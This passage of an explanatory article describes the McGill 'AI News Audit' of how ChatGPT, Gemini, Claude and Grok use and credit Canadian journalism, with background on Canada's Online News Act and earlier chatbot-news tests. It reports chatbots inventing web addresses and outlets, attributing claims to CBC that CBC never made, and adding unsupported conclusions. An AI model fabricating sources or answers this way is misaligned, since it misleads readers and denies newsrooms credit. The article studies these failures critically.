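# The McGill audit of how AI chatbots use and credit Canadian news

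## Canadian news, technology companies and chatbots before 2026

In March 2026 Aengus Bridgman and Taylor Owen of McGill University in Montreal published *AI News Audit*, which tested how four AI chatbots (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok) use Canadian journalism and how often they credit it. The audit quantified a long-running complaint by Canadian publishers. A day after its release the culture minister, Marc Miller, said the government must have "a serious conversation" with AI companies about their use of news, according to Global News' *Time for ‘serious’ talks on how AI uses news media information* (2026).

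### Two ways to answer a news question

Whether a chatbot can credit a newsroom depends a good deal on where its answer comes from. Every chatbot uses a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, each time estimating which piece is likely to come next. The model is trained to do this by software that runs enormous quantities of text through it, including news articles. After each prediction, the software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make later predictions slightly better.

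Training on an article therefore adjusts the model's weights but does not store a copy under the newspaper's name. The wire story about the same event, the government's press release and the Wikipedia entry also adjust those weights. A model can still write "according to CBC News" because those words often appear near facts of that kind, but it is then predicting the phrase without looking up a source. Bridgman and Owen concede that a model's behaviour alone cannot show whether it learned a fact from Canadian journalism or from some other public text.

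A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its maker, the training text contains nothing new. These dates are approximate, and later adjustments to a model, such as fine-tuning on human ratings of its answers, can add some newer information.

With web search off, Bridgman and Owen asked GPT-5 mini about the Bank of Canada's interest-rate decision of June 2024, when the Bank cut its rate. GPT-5 mini was OpenAI's economy model (its cheaper, faster one) at the time of the audit, and OpenAI gives its training cutoff as May 2024, the month before the decision. The model confidently answered that the Bank had held its rate steady. It had been trained on text about earlier announcements but, if the stated cutoff is right, none about this one, so it produced text that resembled a rate announcement. Anthropic's economy model, Claude Haiku 4.5, has a cutoff of February 2025 and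 could in principle answer correctly from its training alone. But it would still be generating likely text, as GPT-5 mini did, and readers would have no source page to open.

When web search is on, the model turns the question into a search query, a search system returns pages with their titles and addresses, and software places text from those pages in the model's input. The model then writes its answer from that text. For the rate decision, the results would probably include the Bank's own announcement and coverage from several newsrooms. The cutoff matters much less because the text in the model's input reports the rate cut. Each page's address comes with its text, so the system only has to keep that address to credit the source. A model working from its weights would have to reconstruct the address and might well invent one.

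A chatbot can credit a news outlet by naming it in the answer or by linking to a news site. The link may appear in the answer itself or in citation data that the company returns with it. Claude and Gemini, for instance, return a structured list of the addresses and titles that their search systems retrieved. Neither naming nor linking ensures that the right newsroom gets the credit. If the search finds a syndicated copy or a competitor's rewrite, the model can cite that page accurately without mentioning the outlet whose reporters did the work.

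Researchers can separate the two kinds of answer because AI companies offer an API, an interface that lets programs send questions to a model. Through an API, researchers can send thousands of questions under identical conditions and turn web search on or off. This is less realistic than using the consumer apps, which add instructions and search features that an API query does not fully reproduce.

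### The Online News Act

Canada had already passed a law on who should pay for news online, though with search engines and social networks in mind. The government based its case on advertising. According to its explanatory page, *The Online News Act*, online advertising in Canada brought in $14 billion in 2022 (dollar amounts here are Canadian unless marked US), and two platforms took roughly 80% of it. Australia had passed a law in 2021 to make large platforms bargain with publishers. Canada's version, Bill C-18, became law in June 2023 and took effect that December.

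Canada's *Online News Act* (2023) concerns what it calls a "digital news intermediary", an online platform that makes news content available to people in Canada. A platform makes news available if it reproduces any portion of it or facilitates access to it by any means, including an index or ranking. A link alone can therefore count, and the platforms campaigning against the bill called it a "link tax".

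The Act applies to such a platform only if there is a significant imbalance of bargaining power between its operator and news businesses. The Government of Canada's *Online News Act Application and Exemption Regulations* (2023) set the thresholds for this test. The operator must have had revenue above $1 billion in the previous year, and the platform must be a search engine or social media service with an average of at least 20 million Canadian visitors or users a month. The Ottawa Business Journal reported that only Google and Meta's Facebook met the criteria when the government published a draft of these rules in September 2023, and that Microsoft's Bing was the next closest.

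A platform that falls under the Act can make voluntary deals with news businesses. If the parties do not reach a deal, they must enter mediated bargaining. If they still disagree, each submits a final offer and an arbitration panel must pick one of the two, which makes an extreme offer risky. Neither Google nor Meta went before such a panel.

Google pressed for a limit on what it might owe and for the right to deal with one collective instead of publisher after publisher. It got both, as Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah (2025) recount in *Canada's News Bargaining Code*, a history of the law from the McGill centre that Owen founded. The Act allows the regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), to exempt a platform from bargaining for up to five years if its agreements with news businesses meet certain criteria. For the largest search engine, the regulations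 set the annual price of meeting one of them, a contribution to the sustainability of Canadian news:

$100 million × CPIₓ ÷ CPI₂₀₂₃

CPI₂₀₂₃ is Canada's consumer price index for 2023, and CPIₓ is the highest annual figure from 2023 up to the year before the payment. If prices have risen 5% since 2023, Google owes $105 million. Because the formula uses the highest figure, the payment cannot shrink when prices fall.

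The regulator approved this arrangement on 28 October 2024. Under the CRTC's *Exemption Order from the Online News Act granted to Google* (2024), the money goes to the Canadian Journalism Collective, which divides it among news businesses according to how many full-time-equivalent employees, excluding freelancers, they have producing original online news. The public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada may receive at most 7%, and other broadcasters together at most 30%. More than 600 news businesses, with 1,435 outlets between them, had answered Google's call for applicants.

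Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah judge that the final regulations effectively turned a bargaining law into a fund, which seems right. Google pays a fixed, indexed sum regardless of how much news it uses or how it uses it, and the exemption covers only Google Search.

The Act applies to platforms that make news available, so Meta could avoid bargaining by carrying no news. On 1 August 2023, after a trial on up to 5% of users, Meta announced that it would remove news for all Canadian users of Facebook and Instagram within weeks (Djuric, 2023). The company's head of public policy in Canada said the law was based on the incorrect premise that Meta benefits unfairly from news (Fortune, 2023).

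The Media Ecosystem Observatory, the McGill research group that Bridgman directs, later estimated that the block had cut views of news on the two services by 11 million a day. Some news still got through, and in October 2024 the CRTC asked Meta to explain how it was complying. According to *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains* (Murray, 2026), the block was still in place in November 2026, and Meta and the government were holding preliminary talks.

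### Why chatbots looked like a different problem

The dispute over the Online News Act concerned companies that show people links to news and sell advertising around them. Publishers resented the terms, but a link on Facebook or in a Google search brought some readers to their sites, where they could see advertisements or buy a subscription. A chatbot can give the substance of a report in its own answer, so the reader may have little reason to visit the newsroom's site and may not learn which newsroom reported the story. "These chatbots are probably not necessarily going to be citing news organizations," Sophia Crabbe-Field told The Canadian Press in April 2025, in a story that iNFOnews.ca carried as *Future legislation compensating news outlets for content must account for AI*.

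She was speaking on the release of her history of the Act, which said the next law of its kind "must account for the challenge of generative AI", since the fight over compensation would increasingly move from platforms to chatbots. One reason is that AI companies need large amounts of accurate, well-written text for training, and in most cases they had taken it from news archives without asking. Another is that chatbots' answers compete with the articles for readers.

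The 2025 report had less evidence on that second point. Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah blame chatbots for a further fall in referral traffic to news sites, but their figures are for social networks (a drop of 67% from Facebook and 50% from X over two years), which is weak evidence about chatbots. The report drew on interviews, parliamentary testimony and press accounts. It did not test what chatbots did with Canadian stories, and Crabbe-Field's statement, qualified with "probably", was a forecast.

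Pricing the use of news was even harder. Anya Schiffrin of Columbia University described four possible measures to the McGill team: what the journalism cost to produce, what it is worth to the AI company, how a deal moves share prices, and how much the use harms the publisher. Each has limits, and the AI companies hold most of the data needed to settle on a price. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, suggested charging different rates for different uses, with a higher rate for training a model than for fetching an article on demand. Her distinction matches the one between answers from a model's weights and answers from web search. A single flat payment for "AI use of news" would combine these two rather different uses.

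The existing Act's wording leaves room for argument about whether it covers chatbots. An answer that quotes or links to an article arguably reproduces a portion of the news or facilitates access to it. An answer that a model writes from its weights, in new words, does not clearly do either. The regulations also cover only search engines and social media services, so someone would first have to decide that a chatbot is one or the other. An official at the Department of Canadian Heritage told the McGill researchers that chatbots might eventually count as making news available if people asked them about current events often enough, and that Parliament could amend the law accordingly. But the official thought AI companies were not yet creating the imbalance that search and social platforms had created. Radsch worried that the size thresholds would cover the established giants but could miss younger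 AI companies already worth billions. Bridgman and Owen read the Act more narrowly, describing its definition as built around linking and display and leaving out synthesis.

By the middle of 2024, OpenAI had signed licensing deals with publishers outside Canada, including The Associated Press, Axel Springer, Le Monde and the Financial Times. The Associated Press gave it access to part of an archive going back to 1985. Axel Springer, a German publisher, licensed its archive for training and agreed to supply summaries of its current journalism for ChatGPT's answers. The largest known deal was with News Corp, which publishes newspapers in the United States, Britain and Australia. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, valued it at US$250 million. Meta, while blocking news in Canada, signed an agreement with Reuters in October 2024 so that its chatbot could answer questions about current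 events.

Most publishers could not expect sums like News Corp's. Schiffrin expected AI companies to offer low millions of dollars to most large outlets, hundreds of thousands to medium ones and about US$20,000 a year to small ones. Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah thought publishers would do better to negotiate together. No single outlet's articles are worth much to a company training on a large share of the web, so a publisher bargaining alone has little leverage, and small ones may never get a meeting. They also considered what had happened in Canada, where Google and Meta had signed private deals with selected publishers before the Online News Act, and the larger publishers had then lost theirs.

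Paul Deegan, president of the publishers' association News Media Canada, agreed with part of this. He told The Canadian Press that AI companies seemed interested only in "one or two leading publishers in any market", although their models also used the work of small community papers. But he did not think the individual deals were a mistake. He thought they could lead to a collective arrangement later and, like publishers' lawsuits, gave everyone a sense of what fair compensation looks like.

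When the audit appeared in March 2026, OpenAI, Google and Meta had between them signed licences with major American and British publishers, some reportedly worth up to US$50 million a year. Bridgman and Owen noted that no Canadian news organisation had reached a comparable agreement. Canada's largest publishers were suing OpenAI.

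## What earlier tests of chatbots and news had found

Before the McGill audit, most research on chatbots and news measured how often the chatbots made mistakes. In an early test, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) for the five top headlines on a given outlet's website. In the larger tests of 2025, researchers checked whether a tool could identify a particular article, whether its answers about current events were accurate, or which sites it linked to. A tool can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another, so the error rates below are not comparable with each other.

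### Identifying an article from an excerpt

In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a test by its partner, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The test compared eight tools that could search the web: ChatGPT, Perplexity and its paid version Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini, and two versions of Grok.

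The researchers chose 20 news publishers and picked ten articles at random from each. They gave each tool an excerpt from every article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, which made 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of a Google search, so a search system could find the right answer. They checked by hand whether each reply had the right article, publisher and address. They labelled replies with the right article and publisher but an invented address "partially incorrect".

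Together the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more queries than it answered, but every other tool was more likely to give a wrong answer than to acknowledge that it couldn't answer. The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 answered more queries correctly than the cheaper versions but also got more wrong, mainly because they gave a definite answer where they could have declined.

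More than half of the replies from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken web addresses, and 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. Grok often gave a bad link even when it had identified the article correctly. The invented addresses suggest that the models were composing links instead of copying them from search results.

Other links worked but sometimes led to syndicated copies on Yahoo News or AOL, which deprived the original publisher of credit and visitors. These copies also let the tools cite publishers that wanted to stay out of AI search. ChatGPT cited a USA Today article republished by Yahoo News, even though USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects web pages for it.

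Publishers usually block crawlers through robots.txt, a file with no legal force that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it, and the free version of Perplexity identified all ten from National Geographic, whose articles were behind a paywall. The Tow Center thought Perplexity might have disregarded the file but acknowledged that a tool could also have found references to the articles on open sites, and it is hard to tell from outside the company which happened.

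Licensing deals did not guarantee correct citation. Time, which had agreements with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers the tools identified most accurately. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner, Hearst, also had an agreement with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts and gave no link for it. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies for three of ten excerpts from the Texas Tribune, one of Perplexity's partners. Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, said the AI companies intended to present partners' content accurately but had not promised to do so every time. Ten excerpts per publisher are too few to show whether a deal helps on average.

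The Tow Center ran each query once, and a second run would probably have produced different replies. It also acknowledged that its task may not reflect typical use, since few people paste in a paragraph and ask who published it. The 60% figure measures how badly the tools traced known text to its source, not how often chatbots' news answers are false.

### Checking whether the answers were accurate

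The BBC tested the more ordinary case, in which someone asks a chatbot about the news. Its journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers it collected from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in December 2024. The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two organisations in 18 countries took part, including CBC and its French-language counterpart, Radio-Canada.

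EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) used 30 questions that audiences had searched for, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" and "Who is the Pope?". Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of the four chatbots these questions in its own language. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had attributed opinions to the broadcaster that it had not expressed. An accuracy issue was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

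| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant lack of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 14% |

The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstated the study's findings by reporting that the chatbots misrepresented news 45% of the time. That figure covers answers with any significant issue, so an accurate answer with no link would count. The rate for inaccuracy was 20%, with little difference between the chatbots. Among answers that cited or referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies.

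Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem. The counts in the report's appendix give a sourcing-problem rate of about 18% for the other three chatbots. About 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page, and 54% made claims about their sources that were wrong or impossible to verify. When CBC asked how that year's Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini wrote that "CBC News reports" highlighted the role of climate change, but none of the five sources it listed was from CBC.

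The test may have encouraged such answers. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's sources where possible, and the EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have complied only by mentioning the broadcaster, without retrieving its pages. Broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers also lifted their blocks for the test. The chatbots therefore had better access to these newsrooms, and were pushed harder to credit them, than in everyday use.

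The BBC's own results give some evidence of improvement. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second. Part of that drop may be due to the questions, which had to be settled further in advance to coordinate 22 organisations. The second round therefore had fewer fast-moving stories, which chatbots are known to handle badly. Rates ranged from 26% to 67% between participants. The researchers advise caution in comparing countries because each participant had only about 120 answers and different journalists judged them.

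Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor at the Université du Québec à Montréal, ran a smaller test limited to Quebec news, which he described in J-Source's *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month*. Every morning in September 2025, he asked seven chatbots in French for the day's five most important news events in the province, each with a three-sentence summary and a link to a specific article. The seven included all four that Bridgman and Owen later tested.

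Roy recorded 839 responses from seven chatbots over thirty mornings. That schedule would produce only 210 replies, so a "response" here must be a single news item. Wilkins reports in *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* that only 311 items (37%) came with the full address of a real article. Another 239 had an incomplete address, such as an outlet's home page, and 140 had one that did not work. The remaining 18% relied on government sites, lobby groups or invented sources instead of real news outlets. Gemini, for instance, attributed a school bus drivers' strike to a non-existent outlet at exemplefictif.ca ("fictional example"), when school buses were off the road that day because of a technical fault.

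Roy judged 47% of the summaries accurate. The raw counts show that this is a share of the 311 items with a usable link. Of those, 142 had accurate summaries, and Roy included four more that were plagiarised. Only about one item in six overall had both a working link and an accurate summary. Many summaries without a usable link may also have been accurate, but a reader could not easily have checked them.

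Some errors contradicted the article cited. La Presse had reported that a trip taking 22 asylum seekers to the northern town of Chibougamau was a success, with 19 of them receiving job offers. Grok cited the article but wrote that the asylum seekers had been mistreated. More often, the chatbots added a conclusion that no source supported. Roy found 111 of these "generative conclusions", such as ChatGPT's statement that an accident north of Quebec City had "reignited the debate on road safety in rural areas", when the article mentioned no such debate.

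Roy's test relied on one professor's ratings of answers to one prompt, so it cannot establish error rates for seven products. But it came closer than the EBU's test to what worries local newsrooms. Most of the EBU questions concerned events that outlets worldwide had covered, so a chatbot could answer them well without any Canadian reporting. A chatbot asked about today's news in Quebec has far fewer sources to draw on.

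### Counting which sites the chatbots cite

Muck Rack, an American company that sells public-relations software, counted the links in chatbot answers but did not check whether the answers were right. In July 2025 it reported that 27% of the links led to journalism (Muck Rack, 2025). In its December update, *What is AI Reading?* (2025), which covered more than a million links from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, the share was just under 25%.

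These figures are weak evidence about news questions, because the sample prompts in the December report are mostly about shopping and brands, such as the return policy for a brand of running shoes or whether an oil-change chain is worth the cost. Journalism supplies a quarter of the links even with such prompts, and the share for questions about current events could be much higher. Muck Rack also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a tool that helps companies appear in chatbots' answers and advises them to seek press coverage to do so.

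Muck Rack found that the chatbots often cited Yahoo Finance, which carries other publishers' articles as well as its own. Muck Rack would count a link to a syndicated copy there as journalism, while the Tow Center would have treated it as a failure to credit the original.

The mix of sources can change quickly. Muck Rack found that Wikipedia dominated in August 2025, until ChatGPT began to cite it less. ChatGPT had also relied heavily on Wikipedia in the EBU test that spring, when Wikipedia pages made up 58% of the 108 sources it cited in its answers to Radio-Canada. The EBU and BBC speculated that this reliance might be explained by the lawsuit against OpenAI by Canadian news organisations, including CBC/Radio-Canada, but they had no evidence of how the lawsuit affected ChatGPT's sources. CBC objected that Wikipedia itself draws on news reporting, sometimes without clear credit, so readers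 can receive a newsroom's work and see only Wikipedia named as the source.

### What nobody had measured at scale

The Tow Center, the broadcasters and Roy all tested chatbots that could search the web, so their results cannot separate what a model had learned in training from what it had retrieved. Muck Rack observed that turning citations on changed the answers, but it did not check what information the models could give without them. No large test had measured how much of Canada's news the models could reproduce from training alone.

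No one had tested at scale whether a chatbot's answer could replace the article. Error rates are a poor guide to this, because publishers could lose more visitors if chatbots improved on every measure in the EBU study. To test it, researchers would have to start with specific articles and compare what each one reported with what the chatbot included in its answer.

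## How the McGill audit was built and checked

Bridgman and Owen used a separate test for each of these gaps. In the training-data test, they turned web search off and asked about 2,267 Canadian news stories to find out what the models had learned in training. In the web-search test, they turned web search on, asked about 140 articles and compared each answer with the article the question was based on. They sent all the questions through the companies' APIs on 27 and 28 February 2026.

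### Choosing the stories

The Media Ecosystem Observatory collects what 79 national Canadian news outlets post on Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, TikTok and Bluesky. Bridgman's team used these posts to find the biggest stories on each of the 777 days from 1 January 2024 to 15 February 2026. They separated English posts from French ones and kept those with a Canadian keyword, such as a province, a prominent politician or the Bank of Canada.

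Software then sorted the posts into stories. It first turned each post into a list of word weights by a method called TF-IDF, which in its usual form gives a word the weight

tf × log(N ÷ df)

where tf is how often the word occurs in the post, N is the number of posts and df is the number of posts that contain the word. "Canada" occurs in so many of these posts that it counts for little, while a rare surname counts for a lot. The software scored the distance between posts from 0 (the same words in the same proportions) to 1 (no words in common) and kept merging the closest groups until none were nearer than 0.7. That is a loose setting. It suits short posts about one event, which may share only a few words, but it can also lump together two stories about the same politician.

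The researchers ranked the stories by how many outlets covered them and how many likes, shares and comments they drew. They took the top two English stories and the top French story of each day, which gave 1,511 English stories and 756 French ones. (A full quota would have been 1,554 and 777, so some days must have had fewer stories than planned.) Because they processed the two languages separately, a big federal story could enter the set twice.

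Bridgman and Owen acknowledge that this method favours the most prominent national events and that the results may not hold for local journalism. They were especially interested in domestic stories with little or no international coverage, because a model with information about those would most plausibly have got it from Canadian newsrooms. But stories that lead the day across dozens of national outlets also tend to get Wikipedia entries and government statements, so the sample is better suited to showing whether a model had information about major Canadian events than to showing where that information came from.

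Qwen3-30B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rewrote each headline as a question that someone might casually ask a chatbot. Every question began with "what", "why", "how" or "who" and included a date. The researchers had first removed outlets' names from the headlines so that the questions would not prompt a model to mention an outlet.

One question was what had led Rachel Notley to step down in January 2024 after nearly ten years as leader of Alberta's New Democratic Party. Such a question contains much of the story, so a model with no other information about the resignation could repeat those facts, add a plausible motive and seem partly informed. The audit guards against this by comparing answers about stories from before and after each model's training cutoff, because guessing should work about equally well for both.

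Each question in this test came with a standing instruction to answer the user's question about Canadian news, ending with "Be concise." Keeping answers short may lead a model to leave out sources it would otherwise have mentioned, but the researchers did not check this by running a version without the instruction.

### The eight models and their cutoffs

All eight models answered the questions in the training-data test. Only the four economy models took the full web-search test, because searching the web costs more per question. The cutoffs below are the ones the audit used.

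| Company | Economy model | Cutoff | Flagship model | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 mini | May 2024 | GPT-5.2 | August 2025 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2025 |
| xAI | Grok 4 Fast | November 2024 | Grok 4 | November 2024 |

Some of these dates are easy to confirm. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5 mini* lists 31 May 2024, and the date for Grok 4 matches the one in Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*.

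The audit's cutoff dates for Anthropic's models are more doubtful. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives each model two dates: a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive, and a "training data cutoff", which can be later. For Haiku 4.5 these are February and July 2025, and the audit used February. For Sonnet 4.6 they are August 2025 and January 2026, but the audit used March 2025. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* instead gives August 2025 as the end of Sonnet's training data, which is inconsistent with the overview but doesn't support March either.

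If Anthropic's dates are right, the audit treated at least five months of news as too recent for Sonnet to have learned, though some of it was probably in the training text. Sonnet would then seem to know more about "unseen" stories than it should, which would shrink the gap between its knowledge of stories from before and after the cutoff. The error would therefore weaken the audit's evidence that the models learned the news in training, but it is unlikely to have produced that evidence.

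Bridgman and Owen describe a flagship as a company's most capable and expensive version, but some of the models they chose were strong without fitting that description. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, which cost US$3 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input, when the company was already selling Claude Opus 4.5 at US$5. Google had released a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, eight days before the queries began.

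### Three ways to ask about an article

For the web-search test, the researchers took articles by seven outlets from Nexis Uni, a database of press articles. Their choice of outlets was limited to those in the database. CBC News, Radio-Canada and La Presse Canadienne, the French-language service of The Canadian Press, are free to read. The Toronto Star, the Montreal Gazette, the National Post and The Logic, a specialist publication on technology and business policy, have paywalls. The seven do not include The Globe and Mail, La Presse or CTV News.

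The researchers chose 20 articles about Canada from each outlet, favouring those that were longer than 800 words, had a lot of original reporting and covered a range of topics. Such articles cost a newsroom the most to produce. They suit a test of whether a chatbot can replace original reporting, but they do not represent the short items that fill much of a daily news site. All 140 articles dated from February 2026, after every model's training cutoff, so a model could get the details only by searching.

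Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out five to eight distinctive facts from each article, such as the name of an interviewee, a dollar amount or a quotation. It also wrote three questions about the article. (The researchers prepared the first five articles by hand to check the method.) For a Toronto Star article about a cancelled condominium project at a shopping mall, the questions were:

- **Generic:** "What's happening with suburban malls and condo development in the Greater Toronto Area?"
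- **Specific:** "I heard a condo project at a Toronto-area mall was cancelled", followed by the detail that buyers had taken less than 10% of the units in advance.
- **Direct:** a request to hear about "the Toronto Star's recent reporting on suburban mall condo cancellations".

Each question was asked twice, once alone and once with "Please cite your sources" added. Three forms of question, each in two versions, were put to four models for each of 140 articles, making 3,360 queries. Of these, 560 used the generic question without the request for sources, which is closest to how most people use a chatbot. Every query started a new conversation so that earlier answers could not affect later ones, and each model used its own company's search tool.

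The audit's software checks whether an answer names the originating outlet by searching for the outlet's name. With the direct form, an answer that merely repeats "the Toronto Star" from the question passes, even if the chatbot's search never found the Star's article. This weakness partly explains the high rates of naming for the direct form.

### Coding the answers

The two tests produced more than 21,000 answers, too many for two researchers to read. The researchers used fixed rules where those were enough, and language models where an answer's meaning had to be interpreted.

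In the web-search test, software searched each answer and the citation data returned with it for the originating outlet's name, and checked web addresses against a list of 76 Canadian news sites. Anyone who applies these rules to the same answers will get the same counts, but some of the definitions are generous. In about 5% of answers, the outlet appeared only in the citation data, and the audit still counts these as "citing the source". A link to any of the 76 sites counts as a link to Canadian news, whether or not that site did the reporting. The list includes Yahoo News Canada, so a link to a syndicated copy there would count.

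Another rule flagged any run of four or more words that appeared in both the answer and the article. "The Bank of Canada" is four words, so a four-word match is poor evidence of copying. The rule also misses paraphrase, which is how chatbots usually reproduce an article's content.

Bridgman and Owen therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge how much of each article an answer had covered. It received the full article, the list of distinctive facts, the question and the answer, and placed the answer on a five-step scale:

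1. No overlap with the article.
2. The general topic only.
3. Partial coverage, with some of the article's own events and findings in new words.
4. Close paraphrase of the key content.
5. Word-for-word reproduction.

The audit counts an answer as covering an article's distinctive reporting if it is at one of the top three steps. Most of the answers that qualified were at step 3, so the result depends heavily on where the researchers set the cutoff.

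For the training-data test, GPT-5.2 classified each answer as showing full, partial or no knowledge of the event, or as a refusal. It also judged how accurate the answer was and whether it named a news outlet as a source, recommended one, made a vague reference such as "Canadian media reported", or didn't refer to outlets at all. The definitions of partial and no knowledge leave some room for confusion. An entirely wrong answer should count as showing no knowledge, but GPT-5.2 sometimes labelled answers "partial" when they were on the right topic but had invented details.

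GPT-5.2 also had much less to check against in this test. It received the original headline and the names of the outlets that had covered the story, but no article. A headline can show that the Bank of Canada cut its rate, but not confirm the reasons, dates and reactions that a longer answer adds, so the coding model had to rely on its training to check those.

### How far two coding models agreed

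To see whether another coder would reach the same judgments, Bridgman and Owen had Qwen3.5-35B, a newer Alibaba model, code the answers again from identical instructions. They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa. A simple percentage can flatter the coders when one label is very common. If each of two coders labelled eight answers in ten "no source" at random, they would still agree on 68% of them. Kappa corrects for this, and the quadratic version penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

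κ = 1 − (Σ (i − j)² × Oᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σ (i − j)² × Eᵢⱼ)

Here i and j are the levels chosen by the first and second coder, numbered in order. Oᵢⱼ is the number of answers that received that pair of levels, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if each coder had used each level as often as they did, but at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

If two coders grade ten answers as 0 (no knowledge), 1 (partial) or 2 (full), they might each give four 0s, three 1s and three 2s and agree on eight answers. On one of the remaining answers, the first coder gives a 1 and the second gives a 2. On the other, they do the reverse. Each disagreement counts as 1, so the actual total is 2. Random grading would produce an average of 4.2 one-step disagreements and 2.4 two-step disagreements. Each two-step disagreement counts as 4, so the expected total is 4.2 + 9.6 = 13.8. Kappa is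 1 − 2 ÷ 13.8, or 0.86. If both disagreements had been between 0 and 2, the actual total would be 8 and kappa would fall to 0.42, although the coders would still have agreed on eight of the ten answers.

The audit's values were:

| What the models coded | Test | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Number of Canadian sources | Training-data | 0.94 |
| How the answer refers to outlets | Training-data | 0.85 |
| Knowledge of the event | Training-data | 0.70 |
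| Accuracy | Training-data | 0.49 |
| Use of paywalled content (yes or no) | Web-search | 0.80 |
| Coverage of the article | Web-search | 0.78 |
| Accuracy | Web-search | 0.50 |

The two models agreed closely on whether and how an answer credited an outlet. Their weighted disagreement on accuracy was about half what chance would produce, so the audit's figures for how often answers were right or wrong deserve the least confidence. Bridgman and Owen attribute this disagreement to the subjectivity of the judgment. The missing articles may have contributed in the training-data test, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because agreement was no better in the web-search test, where the coders had the full text.

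Quadratic weighting also assumes that the labels have a natural order, and some of these don't quite. Recommending an outlet is not obviously closer than a vague reference is to naming the outlet as a source, and the accuracy scale includes "unverifiable", which has no natural place between right and wrong.

### Checks against people and consumer apps

Two language models can agree and both be wrong, so the coding also needed a check against human judgment. The researchers' only such check was to review a random sample of 100 coded answers by hand. They report "high agreement" on how answers referred to outlets but give no figure, and say most disagreements were over whether an answer showed partial or full knowledge.

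A hundred answers across four companies is about 25 each, too few to show whether GPT-5.2 graded one company's chatbot more leniently than another's. This is a concern because GPT-5.2 was grading OpenAI's models and, in the training-data test, its own answers. The kappa values don't rule out such a bias, since the researchers calculated them for all the companies together. GPT-5.2 did give ChatGPT the lowest coverage score in the web-search test, but a low score is not much of a criticism in an audit about chatbots replacing journalism.

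Bridgman and Owen write that their primary findings depend less on this sample because they rest on rule-based measures. That is true of names and links in the web-search test, but the figures for what the chatbots knew, how they credited outlets from memory and how much of an article they covered come from the language models' coding.

The researchers also put the same five questions from the training-data test to both the ChatGPT and Claude apps, on events ranging from a gold heist at Toronto's Pearson Airport to an Air Canada flight attendants' strike. The apps' answers were typically three to five times as long as those from the API, but none of the ten named a Canadian outlet as a source. This is some evidence that the instruction "Be concise" was not the only reason the models left sources out. When asked about the strike, GPT-5.2 had recommended five Canadian outlets through the API,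 while the ChatGPT app mentioned none.

With web search on, the apps' results were more mixed. The researchers tested the apps on five articles, and neither app reproduced the distinctive reporting of the Toronto Star or The Logic. Claude found facts that the Star had reported about the cancelled project at Cloverdale Mall but credited them to Toronto Life, a free magazine site. Neither app found the Radio-Canada article. But ChatGPT cited several Canadian outlets for a story on Indigenous rights, and Claude's app credited Canadian sources better than any other configuration in the audit.

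Bridgman and Owen conclude that the apps credit sources no better than the API does, and sometimes worse. Their trial supports this for answers without web search but not for answers with it. The trial used five articles, too few to overturn the main web-search results, but it gives little reason to assume that those results also describe the apps. The researchers did not test the Gemini or Grok apps.

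Bridgman and Owen also left out Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. This is a large gap, because they call the overviews "arguably among the most common ways" people now come across AI summaries of news. The audit's results for Gemini cannot fill it. Although the overviews run on Gemini, they typically show links to their sources and may retrieve pages differently.

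The researchers did not preregister the study, which would have required publishing their plan of analysis before collecting data. They refined the coding scheme during the analysis, including the threshold for counting an article as covered. This is often necessary with a new kind of data, but it means they could see the effect of a definition before settling on it.

### The use of AI, the cost and the funding

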